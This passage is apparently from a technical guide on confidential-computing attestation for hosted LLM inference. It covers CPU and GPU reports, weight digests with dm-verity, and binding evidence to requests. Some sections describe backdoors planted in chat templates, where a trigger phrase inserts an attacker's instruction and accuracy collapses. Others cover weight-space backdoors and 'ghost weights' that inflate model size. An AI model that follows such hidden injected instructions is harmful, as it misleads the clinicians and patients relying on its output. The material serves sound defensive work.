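A verifier that compares only the measurement will miss the debug flag. With debugging on, AMD's firmware lets the hypervisor decrypt the machine's memory and write to it, so the provider could read the patient notes or replace the inference engine. The policy that contains the flag isn't part of the launch digest, so a machine in debug mode has the same measurement as a protected one. TDX also keeps its attributes, including the debug flag, outside MRTD. This mistake is harder to make on Nitro, because an enclave in debug mode can't produce the right PCRs.

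AMD's report has four firmware versions because the provider can replace the firmware while virtual machines are running. The current version may be patched even though the machine launched on an older, vulnerable one, and only the launch version would show this. The hypervisor chooses the "reported" version, but the firmware never accepts a value above the installed one, so the provider can understate its firmware version but not overstate it. The hospital needs a minimum version and should apply it to the launch version as well.

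AMD also lets the hypervisor request a report about a machine directly. Such a report has zeros in the report data and a special value in the field for the requester's privilege level. It is genuine, but nothing inside the machine took part in producing it, so it can't contain the hospital's nonce. The nonce is even more important because AMD's report, unlike Amazon's document, has no timestamp.

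### The signature chains

AMD's firmware signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets in the individual chip and from the reported firmware version. AMD's online service supplies a certificate for this key, and the IETF wiki explains that the certificate chains to one for the whole product family and then to AMD's root. Because the key depends on the version, a report signed under old firmware needs a different certificate from one signed under new firmware.

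A cloud company can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of the VCEK. The company gets the VLEK from AMD and loads it into the firmware, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation. The VLEK has its own intermediate certificate, which AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) calls the ASVK, under the same kind of root as the VCEK's. The report identifies which key signed it, and a verifier that has only the VCEK chain will reject a valid report signed with a VLEK.

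On Intel processors, the TDX module produces a report that only software on the same physical machine can check. Intel's quoting enclave, a small isolated program, checks the report and signs a version called a quote, which anyone can verify. A chain of certificates links the quoting enclave's key to Intel's root through a certificate for the particular processor and its firmware level. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for passing on the contents of a quote, has fields for the module's measurement and signer as well as for MRTD and the four registers. A verifier should also check the module's measurement and signer, since the module does the measuring.

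Amazon includes the whole certificate chain in the document. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* tells verifiers to download the root certificate once, check its fingerprint, and confirm that every certificate in the chain is within its validity dates. Unlike AMD and Intel, which vouch for machines that other companies run, Amazon uses its signature to vouch for its own. That probably doesn't matter if the hospital doubts only an AI company that rents servers from Amazon, but it does if the hospital also doubts Amazon.

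Amazon has a second kind of attestation document, for whole virtual servers, which numbers its registers differently. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1 relate to early boot code that Amazon controls, and they always hold the same constants so that Amazon can update that code. A verifier that treated PCR0 as the digest of the image, as it is in an enclave, would accept every server, whatever its image.

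### The GPU's own report

NVIDIA burns a secret key, the device identity key, into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the steps that follow on an H100, the first NVIDIA GPU to support confidential computing, by recording the traffic between the driver and the GPU.

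When the GPU starts, each part of its firmware verifies NVIDIA's signature on the next part before running it. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its secret and measurements of that firmware, so different firmware gives a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. The GPU driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, also agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. They derive 44 keys from this secret to protect the data they exchange, because the provider can tap the connection between them.

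A verifier program in the virtual machine then checks the GPU:

1. It collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, and replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one.
2. It checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It fetches the report from the GPU and checks the signature. The report contains 64 records of measurements, covering firmware and configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
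4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.
5. It compares every measurement in the report with the values that the files allow.

The verifier downloads the reference files for the versions listed in the report, so an old driver with a known flaw can still match its reference values. A match shows that NVIDIA released this combination of versions. To exclude old releases, the verifier needs a minimum version here too. The firmware is closed, so the hospital also has to take the reference values from NVIDIA.

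### How one CPU report can cover the GPU

The hospital can rely on the CPU's report alone, without seeing the GPU's, if the machine image checks the GPU at boot and shuts down when the check fails. The verifier program is part of the image, so the CPU's measurement covers it. A machine that is running and has the right measurement must therefore have passed the GPU check.

This argument depends on what the image does with a failed check. In Gu and colleagues' description, the verifier reports its result and the user "can choose" to set the GPU to its ready state, in which it accepts work. The user here is the software in the virtual machine, which the provider wrote. An image could log the failure and carry on, or set the GPU to ready without checking anything, and its measurement would be just as valid. The hospital's engineers have to find this step in the source and confirm three things:

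- the machine stops on any failure, including when it can't reach NVIDIA's service;
- the check finishes before the machine opens a connection for patient notes;
- the machine repeats the check if the GPU resets or the provider detaches and reattaches it.

Alternatively, the provider can send both reports. A GPU report alone shows only that a genuine GPU produced it, and the provider could have collected it from another machine. Secret Network links the two reports by putting the GPU report's nonce into the AMD report data, next to a fingerprint of the certificate for the machine's encrypted connections. The hospital can then see the GPU's versions and apply its own minimum. NVIDIA also runs a remote service that verifies the CPU and GPU evidence together. This saves the hospital work, but NVIDIA then supplies the GPU, the reference values and the verdict.

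Some deployments enforce the check by withholding a secret. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model's weights stay encrypted until a separate key server has verified the machine, so a machine that fails can't run the model. This works for a company protecting a private model, but the hospital's model is public, so the provider can run it without a key. The hospital can instead have its own software withhold the patient notes until the evidence passes.

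### What the closed design hides

Gu and colleagues had to infer much of the design from the driver's behaviour and from patents, because they didn't have the source code of the GPU's firmware or of the main libraries of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU. They couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, since it is one processor according to an NVIDIA talk and another according to the patents. They note that both are inside the trusted part of the chip, so the answer doesn't affect security.

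Other gaps matter more, including control registers on the H100 that a hostile host can still read in confidential mode. The researchers tested the whole 16 MB register space with about 4.2 million reads. The share that returned values fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what the registers behind those 1,042 reads are for, so nobody outside the company can say whether exposing them is harmless.

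They also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. They marked both secrecy and integrity as unknown for the most important route, which CUDA uses for the model's weights, the user's data and the GPU program. They could see the CUDA library requesting encryption keys but not how it used them. They call their account of how it protects the data "reasoned speculation".

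On the routes the researchers could see, most of the data was encrypted, but some of the surrounding information was not. Commands from the driver to the GPU had readable headers, and the researchers concluded that an attacker on the host could change the queue positions and so reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals that confirm the GPU has erased its memory were also unprotected. The researchers didn't recover any prompts or weights, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. A hospital can reasonably accept this level of assurance, but it is relying on NVIDIA's engineering rather than outside inspection.

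The tests used a single H100 because the researchers' platform did not support more. The results are therefore of limited use for judging the hospital's model, whose 140 GB of weights won't fit in one H100's 80 GB of memory. NVIDIA later added a mode for several H100s that encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt both.

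### What a valid report proves

Once the hospital has checked the signature chain, policy, versions, measurement and nonce on an AMD report, it knows that a genuine AMD processor, with firmware at least as new as the reported version, started a virtual machine with exactly the measured initial memory and the reported policy. It also knows that software in that machine later requested a report containing the hospital's nonce. If the image checks the GPU properly, the hospital knows too that a genuine NVIDIA GPU matched NVIDIA's reference values when the machine checked it.

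The measurement describes only the machine's state at launch. If an attacker breaks into the inference server through a bug a week after boot, the measurement stays the same. Requesting another report doesn't reveal the break-in, because a new report with a new nonce repeats the old launch measurement. The new report shows that the machine is still running, but not that its software is still intact. TDX's extendable registers can record later events, but only those that the software adds. The weights are also loaded after the measurement, so they need a separate check.

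A valid report also does not mean that the code is good, since the processor would sign a report for an inference server that copies every patient note to the provider's disk. NVIDIA says that its design does not protect against flaws in the application or a provider that switches the machine off. Relying on a report also assumes that the vendors' signing keys are still secret, since anyone who has extracted one can forge a report.

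### The running cost

Confidential computing slows a GPU server down because the CPU and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the slowdown on one server with an Intel Xeon processor and eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode and once without. They both work for Confidential.ai, the company behind Kettle, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also publish unfavorable results.

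NVIDIA tested an HGX B300 server, which has the next version of the same GPU, also with TDX. The server ran Qwen3.5-397B in an 8-bit format, with 4 to 256 requests at a time. Both teams used SGLang, an open-source inference engine, for the inference results below.

| Test | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, modified SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, quantized; ten request shapes | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
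| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s, modified SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, modified SGLang | The same | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| NVIDIA, HGX B300, modified SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B; 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA, HGX B300, modified SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B; 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training in bf16 or on a tuned mixture-of-experts model | 10% to 13% |

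The models and GPUs differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the two teams got similar results where their tests were most alike. With 1,024 tokens in and out and 32 simultaneous requests, NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3%, and Asad and Grunseid measured 5.2% and 7.0% in two runs on eight GPUs. NVIDIA's summary that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal speed reflects the better results in its own table. The table also omits the delay before the first word of an answer, although NVIDIA lists it among its measurements.

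The slowdown in confidential mode depends more on the software than on the hardware. Each command that the CPU sends to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A server that sends many small commands for every token adds this delay each time, while one that records the commands and sends them as a batch mostly avoids it. In standard SGLang, copying each new token back to the CPU caused a larger loss. The GPU normally keeps working during the copy, but in confidential mode it waited, and its utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed almost all of that loss.

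A provider whose standard software loses 39% of its throughput would need about 64% more GPU time for the same work, so it would have a strong reason to switch the protection off. The hospital could ask for the inference engine's version and settings when the provider quotes a price, since a large surcharge for confidential mode may reflect an unmodified engine.

The performance loss also depends on the length of the hospital's inputs and outputs. Summarising a long record takes many tokens in and few out. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading the input and comparatively little while writing the output. On eight GPUs with 1,024 input tokens, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers, give or take about two points. The hospital can avoid the loss from traffic between GPUs because its 140 GB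 model fits in the 183 GB of usable memory on one B200. The nearest test is the one on Qwen2.5-72B, although that copy was quantized and so smaller.

Starting the machine also takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data was copied to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those rates, loading the hospital's weights would take about 40 seconds instead of three. In another of their tests, the confidential rate was about 10 GB per second. They didn't time attestation or the virtual machine's start-up. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

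Neither team measured a model spread over more than one server. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends and over the slower encrypted connection. A model such as Kimi K2, which needs at least 16 GPUs, would have this problem on servers with eight GPUs each.

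## Fixing the model weights: digests and checks at loading

The server reads the weights from disk after the measurement, so the hospital could receive a valid report for the right inference server even though that server loads a cheaper model. To rule this out, the hospital needs a digest of the model it tested, and the measured software has to reject any data that doesn't match the digest.

### Three ways to take a weights digest

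The simplest weights digest is the SHA-256 hash of a single file. Some formats, such as GGUF, which is common for quantized models, put a whole model in one file, and anyone can compute the digest with a standard command. But SHA-256 processes a file in order, so checking any part of a 140 GB file means reading all of it, and extra processor cores don't help. A mismatch also doesn't show which part differs.

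Developers usually publish a large model as dozens of files. An engineer can hash each file, write the names and digests into a list in a fixed order, and hash the list:

*d* = *H*(name₁ ‖ *H*(file₁) ‖ name₂ ‖ *H*(file₂) ‖ …)

Hashing each file separately lets several cores work at once and shows which file caused a mismatch. The list of digests should include file names because programs find files by name, so a renamed file may go unread or take the place of another. The list also has to be complete. Some engines load every suitable file they find in the model's folder, so the software should reject files that aren't on the list.

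A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a program check a small piece of the model without reading the rest. To build the tree, a tool cuts the data into small blocks and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until a single hash is left, the root hash. The root hash is 32 bytes long and changes if any bit of the data changes, so it can serve as the weights digest. Software can then check each block when reading it from the disk, which is useful because the provider controls the disk.

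Linux can build one hash tree for a whole disk or, with fs-verity, one for each file. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, enabling fs-verity on a file makes it read-only, and any read of corrupted data fails. The measured software still needs a list of each file's name and root hash.

### What to include besides the weights

The summaries depend on more than the weights, so the digest should also cover:

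- the tokenizer, because a changed one can alter how the model splits dangerous strings, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes;
- the configuration, which sets the model's shape and limits, such as the longest input it accepts;
- the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the text format the model learned in training;
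- adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour and leave the original weights alone;
- any code that comes with the model and runs when the engine loads it.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a model's chat template and leaving the weights as they were. The researchers altered the templates in GGUF files of eighteen models from seven families, adding fewer than ten lines to a program that may have hundreds. When the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template inserts the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's. With the trigger, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, the researchers measured no loss, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the change. The altered files also passed the automated security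 scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

For the hospital, the template's trigger could be a drug name, and a digest of the weights alone would still match. A digest of a whole GGUF file covers the template because the format stores both together. In a model of many files, the template is usually in the tokenizer's settings or in a separate file, which has to be on the list. Engines can also accept a different template as a start-up option, so the hospital should check the settings file for one.

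Leaving out an adapter can matter just as much. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* trains an adapter, with about 2% as many parameters as the model, to stop the model from repeating protected details. Under adversarial prompts, Ministral-8B leaked such details word for word in every output without the adapter and in 18% of outputs with it. The base weights have the same digest in both cases, so the paper hashes the base weights and the adapter together.

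### Equal bytes, equal numbers and good models

Two models with the same digest have the same bytes, but the same weights can have different digests depending on how they are saved. Saving a model's 70 billion weights as thirty files instead of one changes the file digests, and so does reordering the weights within a file or editing a description field.

Tinfoil packs the weights for its service with a tool called Modelwrap, which can produce different root hashes for identical weights. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that the root hash depends only on the model's version on Hugging Face and a numbered "pack schema", a frozen recipe for the file layout and the tools. Packing the same version under schema 2 instead of schema 1 rearranges the bytes, which changes the root hash. According to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the tool also derives a salt, an extra value that goes into every hash,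 from the model's name and version, so identical files copied into another repository get a different root hash.

A digest of the weights alone would avoid these false alarms. The open-source engine llama.cpp has a tool that computes one for GGUF files, per tensor (an array of weights) or for the whole model. Hugging Face's *llama-gguf-hash* explains that an ordinary file hash is unsuitable for checking whether the weights are the same after someone has updated the metadata. The tool can help the hospital's engineers find out why two files differ, but it is a poor basis for the contract because it leaves out the metadata, which includes the chat template. Its default hash function, xxh64, is built for speed and gives no protection against deliberate forgery. Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp*, the tool's source code, includes SHA-256 as an option.

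The contract should therefore name the digest and the repository, version, packing tool and schema used to produce it. If the provider's digest doesn't match, the hospital should first ask how the provider packed the files. An official 8-bit copy also has its own digest, which doesn't show that it came from the 16-bit original unless a TEE ran the conversion and attested to it, as *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

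A matching digest also doesn't mean that the model is good or safe. In a study of 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters, Tanveer (2026), *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, inserted hidden behaviours by changing a small share of a finished model's weights. If the hospital takes its reference digest from an altered file, every later check of that file will succeed. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, separates integrity claims, in which someone vouches that a model has a certain digest, from provenance claims about how someone made it. Neither kind of claim describes how the model behaves. The hospital has to test the model and record the digest with the results, and even then a backdoor with an unknown trigger could pass the tests.

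### The hash tree for 140 GB

Modelwrap relies on dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a read-only disk against a hash tree. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives the structure of the tree. With blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes, each block holds 128 hashes. For the hospital's 140 GB of weights, this gives:

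| Level | What the blocks contain | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4, together with the salt. The four levels of hashes contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.10 GB, which is 0.79% of the weights. Each level is 128 times smaller than the one below, so the total approaches

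1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

and larger models need the same proportion. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB.

To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry at level 1. It then hashes the level 1 block and compares that with the entry at level 2, and so on up to the root. This takes five hashes of 4 KB each, instead of a hash of all 140 GB. The kernel keeps the hash blocks it has checked in memory, and 128 neighbouring data blocks share one level 1 block, so reading a file in order takes little more than one hash per block. A textbook tree, which hashes in pairs, would need 26 levels for the same data.

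The hashes can stay on the provider's disk. If the provider changes a block of weights and its entry at level 1, the level 1 block no longer matches its hash in level 2. If the provider then corrects every higher level, the root hash changes. Only the root hash needs protection, and it is small enough to put in the software that the processor measures.

### How Modelwrap links the tree to the measurement

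Modelwrap, which is open source, works like this:

1. The tool downloads a specific version of the model from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges the folder in a standard way.
2. It writes the folder into a read-only disk image, builds the hash tree and outputs the root hash.
3. The provider puts the root hash in the settings file, which the processor's measurement covers through the kernel command line.
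4. At boot, the machine checks the settings file, then opens the weights disk with dm-verity and the root hash from the file.
5. The inference engine reads the weights. The kernel checks every block, and if one doesn't match, the engine receives an error instead of the data.

Tinfoil's blog post describes the root hash as on the command line itself, while its infrastructure documentation includes the settings file in between. Either way, the processor doesn't measure the weights themselves, but it measures software that can't read any other weights from that disk. The provider can still unplug or corrupt the disk, but then the model fails to load. The kernel does the checking, so the inference engine needs no changes and Tinfoil can use the public version of vLLM, a popular engine.

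For a public model, the hospital can confirm the root hash by running the tool on the same model version with the same schema. The tool runs inside a container that Tinfoil has pinned by digest, with fixed versions of the programs that write the disk image and build the tree. If an engineer runs the tool directly on a laptop, the root hash depends on the program versions installed there, so a mismatch could occur even if the weights are the same.

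The settings file also gives the size of the packed model, which is 62.6 GB in Tinfoil's example for Gemma 4 31B. That is about what 31 billion numbers take up at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy would need only about 16 GB, so the hospital can spot many quantized copies before recomputing anything. The example also sets the name that the server gives the model in its responses. The provider can choose any name, but the path to the weights, which is set separately, contains the root hash.

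The hospital's engineers should also check how the measured software sets up dm-verity, because some options weaken it:

- With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block and passes it to the engine anyway.
- With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks a block only the first time it reads it from the disk. According to the kernel documentation, this detects changes made while the machine is off but not changes made while it is running. A provider that controls the disk can make both.

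Details such as the block size and the hash function are normally stored in a header on the disk, which the kernel leaves other software to verify. Modelwrap ignores this header, which the provider could have edited. Its program for opening the disk has the block sizes and hash function built in, reads the size of the data from the settings file and computes the salt itself.

Finally, the engine must read the model only from the checked disk. A settings file that correctly names the weights could also make the engine download an adapter from the internet, which dm-verity would not detect.

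### What the check costs

Each model version has to be packed only once. Tinfoil reports that packing took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, just over 4 minutes for the 183 GB of gpt-oss-120B files, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB of Kimi K2. At those rates, the hospital's model would take between three and three and a half minutes, plus the download. The hospital needs the same time to confirm the root hash. After that, it only has to compare 32 bytes until the model changes.

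The check slows loading more. With the files on a fast disk and none of them already in memory, Tinfoil found that reading them took about 80% longer with the check. If a disk delivers 7 GB per second, reading 140 GB would take 20 seconds without the check and about 36 seconds with it. Linux 6.19 improves such reads by roughly 35%, and Tinfoil plans to adopt it.

The delay may matter less than the percentage suggests. At the slower rate that Asad and Grunseid measured for copying data to a GPU in confidential mode, moving these weights takes about 40 seconds. If the server reads and copies at the same time, copying could take longer than reading. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the engine no longer reads the disk, so the check doesn't slow down the summaries. A provider that rarely restarts machines would hardly notice the delay, but one that starts a new machine for every surge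 of requests would notice it more.

### Other ways to check the weights

| Method | When the check happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate disk with a hash tree | Every read | Slower loading |
| Weights inside the machine image | Every read | A new image of over 140 GB for each software update |
| One hash at start-up | Once, before the server accepts requests | Unsafe if the server reads the disk again afterwards |
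| Signature check after download | Once, before loading | The provider can change the disk afterwards |

If a provider puts the weights inside the machine image, the check that already protects the system files protects them too. This is about as secure as putting the weights on a separate disk, but it takes more work. A provider with ten models would have to maintain ten large images and rebuild all of them to fix one driver, and anyone reproducing the software would have to process the weights as well. With Modelwrap, Tinfoil keeps one software image and attaches the model each customer needs.

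The prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* instead hashes the weights once at start-up, inside the TEE, and uses that digest in the evidence for all later requests. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the weights were stored at 16 bits per number, the rate was roughly 0.25 to 0.28 GB per second, and the hospital's 140 GB would take eight to nine minutes. Hashing the files in parallel should shorten this. The method suits a provider that wants one image to load any model and report correctly which one it loaded. The launch measurement then doesn't identify the model, so the report has to include the digest in another field.

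Hashing at start-up is safe only if the engine uses the same copy that the software hashed. If a program hashes the files on disk and the engine then reads them again, the provider's disk could supply the genuine weights for the first read and a cheaper model for the second. Chantasantitam and colleagues give a rule for the same problem with training data. If the whole dataset fits in the TEE's protected memory and stays there, one hash at loading is enough. If it stays on an untrusted disk, the software has to measure each piece whenever it uses it. A server doesn't need 140 GB of spare memory to do this. It can copy one piece at a time into protected memory, hash it, send that same copy to the GPU, and refuse requests until the complete digest has matched.

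A signature check after download leaves the same gap between checking and loading. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A developer uses it to sign a model's files, and anyone who downloads them can verify the signature. This detects files altered on the way to the provider, but Tinfoil points out that a malicious hypervisor can change the disk after the check. And if the provider runs the check outside a TEE, the hospital must trust the provider's claim that it happened.

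Unlike Modelwrap, signatures provide evidence of who published the model. Modelwrap shows that the weights match a particular version in a particular Hugging Face repository, but not that the repository belongs to the model's real developer. The hospital can combine the two by verifying the developer's signature on the files before it computes the root hash.

### When the weights are secret

Many providers don't publish their weights. Suppose the hospital moves to a model that its developer has fine-tuned on medical text and wants to keep private. The developer can still pack the weights with Modelwrap, and the measurement still covers the root hash through the settings file. The hospital can't recompute the hash without the weights, but it can record it.

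Like a measurement without source code, the root hash then shows only whether something has changed. While the root hash and the settings stay the same, the hospital's earlier test results still apply. If the root hash changes, the hospital should repeat its tests, because it can't tell an improvement from a cheaper replacement. The hospital also can't learn from the root hash how large the model is or what data the developer used.

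The root hash reveals almost nothing about the weights. Imamura notes that a hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Nobody could realistically guess billions of trained numbers, but someone could find a short system prompt by hashing likely prompts until one matched. A developer who publishes a digest of a prompt should therefore hash the prompt together with a long random value. Someone could also pack well-known public models by the developer's recipe and compare the root hashes. A match would expose a public model sold unchanged as a private one, but altering a single weight would prevent the match.

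A fixed digest also doesn't stop a developer from exaggerating a model's size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) studies services that publish a commitment to their secret weights and then prove mathematically that each answer came from those weights. It shows how to fill a large model with "ghost weights" that do no useful work. Each layer of a language model computes two terms, multiplies each by a matrix and adds the results to its input. If both matrices contain only zeros, the layer returns its input unchanged, whatever its other weights are. A developer could add dozens of such layers to a small model, advertise the total number of parameters and pass every check, because the weights are the ones it committed to.

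Gong and colleagues' dishonest provider also saves money, because it runs only the small model and constructs the proof for the large one. In a TEE, an open-source engine would also do the large model's useless arithmetic, so most of that saving would disappear. But the hospital could still pay a large model's price for a small model's summaries. Public weights avoid this problem because anyone can inspect them.

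Imamura proposes a way to evaluate secret weights without seeing them. An open-source audit program runs inside a TEE with a GPU, loads the weights, computes their digest and runs a benchmark, for example on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the input. The attestation report covers the digest, the benchmark settings and the score. Later, the inference server reports the digest of the weights it has loaded. If the two digests match, the hospital can conclude that the model it is using got that score.

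Imamura's prototype audits a short Python script on Intel SGX rather than a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system for an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 that attests operations on large language models, including evaluation, and reported less than 11% overhead for common operations. Imamura also points out that the developer can run many audits and publish only the best. The hospital should therefore choose the benchmark and its settings itself. Test questions that the developer hasn't seen would be better still, since a developer can train a model on a public benchmark.

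A cryptographic commitment allows a finer check than a plain digest, which can only be checked with all the data. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for services that score AI answers with a private model, registers a commitment from which the provider can reveal single values, each with a proof that it belongs to the committed weights. Each value's identifier is a hash of the model's name, the layer, the matrix's role and shape, and how the proof reads the matrix, so the provider can't present a value from one place as a value from another. An auditor can use these values to connect a computation to the registered model without receiving the model. The commitment still has the limit that Gong and colleagues found, because it fixes which weights the provider used but doesn't show whether they are any good.

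### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

The developer of the medical model may also want to hide the weights from the provider. Encrypting the disk isn't enough, because the machine needs the key to load the model, and the provider runs the machine. So the developer releases the key only after it has checked an attestation report:

1. The developer encrypts the packed weights and gives the provider the encrypted file.
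2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. Software inside it creates a key pair and requests a report, with a digest of the public key in the report data.
3. The developer's key server checks the report's signature, firmware versions, policy and measurement, and compares the public key with the digest.
4. The key server encrypts the disk key with that public key. Only the software that holds the private key, inside the machine, can decrypt it.
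5. The machine decrypts each block of weights as it reads it and checks the result against the hash tree.

Both parts of step 5 are necessary. Modelwrap encrypts with AES-XTS, a standard disk encryption method that hides the data but doesn't detect changes. Without the hash tree to catch changes, if the provider altered an encrypted block, the machine would decrypt it to meaningless numbers and load a damaged model.

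Modelwrap derives the encryption key for each packed model from a 64-byte master key and the model's root hash. The machine that opens the file derives the key the same way. A developer that gives a machine the master key therefore trusts that machine with every model packed with that key, and may prefer a separate master key for each model.

The key server needs a current list of approved measurements. Every software update changes the measurement, and if the developer hasn't approved the new one, restarted machines can't load the model. If the developer leaves old measurements on the list, the provider can reinstall an old version with a known security hole and get the key there.

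This protects the developer, who stands to lose the model. The hospital benefits indirectly if the developer and the provider are separate companies, because the developer has a reason to check every machine before the weights reach it. If one company fills both roles, it is checking its own machines, and the hospital has to verify the reports itself.

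## Tying the evidence to one request and its answer

The hospital can now confirm which software a machine started and which weights that software accepts, but it cannot confirm that the machine processed a particular patient's notes. The provider could still attest one machine and send the notes to another.

### From the report to the answer

Closing this gap takes five steps:

1. The measured software generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
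2. The hospital's client program picks a nonce and sends it.
3. The measured software hashes its public key together with the nonce, puts the digest in the report data and asks the processor for a report.
4. The client checks the report, then sends the notes over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
5. The software runs the model and signs digests of the weights, the notes and the summary.

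Write S(*k*, …) for a signature with key *k*, *M* for the measurement, *pk* and *sk* for the public and private keys, *w* for the weights digest, *x* for the notes and *y* for the summary. The nonces are *n* for the report and *n*′ for this request. The hospital then holds two signed objects:

report = S(chip key, *M* ‖ *H*(*pk* ‖ *n*))

receipt = S(*sk*, *w* ‖ *H*(*x*) ‖ *H*(*y*) ‖ *n*′)

The chip vendor's certificate authenticates the report, which identifies the program and its public key. If only the program has the matching private key, *sk*, then only that program can have signed the receipt.

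| Missing link | What the provider could then do |
|---|---|
| Key generated inside the TEE | Keep a copy of the key and answer in the machine's place |
| Digest of the key in the report data | Show one machine's report next to another machine's key |
| Fresh nonce | Present a report or receipt from before it changed the software |
| Connection that ends inside the TEE | Read the notes, alter them or send them elsewhere |
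| Signature over weights, input and output | Deny later which model gave which answer |

A report can't show that the private key stayed in the TEE, because AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that a valid report doesn't show how the software made the key, how good its random numbers were, or who else has a copy. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where some forms of a random-number instruction could return predictable values and still signal success. The hospital's engineers have to read the code that generates the key and check that it doesn't accept a key from outside.

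The hospital also has to choose the nonce itself. If the machine chose it, the provider could replay an old report with its old nonce. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft receipt format, requires the party that checks freshness to supply the nonce, with at least 64 bits of randomness. RFC 9334 also allows timestamps and epoch identifiers, which are shared values that change at intervals. Either lets one report serve many customers, but an old report stays acceptable until the period ends.

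Some services rely on the key for freshness. Tinfoil's JavaScript client normally fetches the report through a caching proxy, and a cached report can't contain a nonce that the client has just picked. The proxy can't forge a report, because the client checks it against AMD's root certificate. A provider can't reuse an old report without the matching private key, which existed only in the memory of a machine that has since shut down. If that key leaked, though, the old report would work again.

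The connection matters because many companies decrypt incoming requests at a load balancer, which then passes them to a server. A load balancer outside the TEE could read the patient notes and send them anywhere. To prevent this, the client compares the digest of the key that the server presents with the digest in the report data. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) considers two ways a provider might try to get around this check. If the provider attaches a genuine report to a connection that ends elsewhere, the client computes the digest from the key presented on that connection, and the two digests don't match. If the provider passes encrypted traffic along to the genuine machine, the digests match, but the provider sees only ciphertext.

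Web browsers don't let a page make this comparison, and some customers need their own server in the middle, for example to add a password. For these cases, Tinfoil encrypts the body of each message to a key from the attestation. The server in the middle can read the headers, which it needs for routing, but not the body.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

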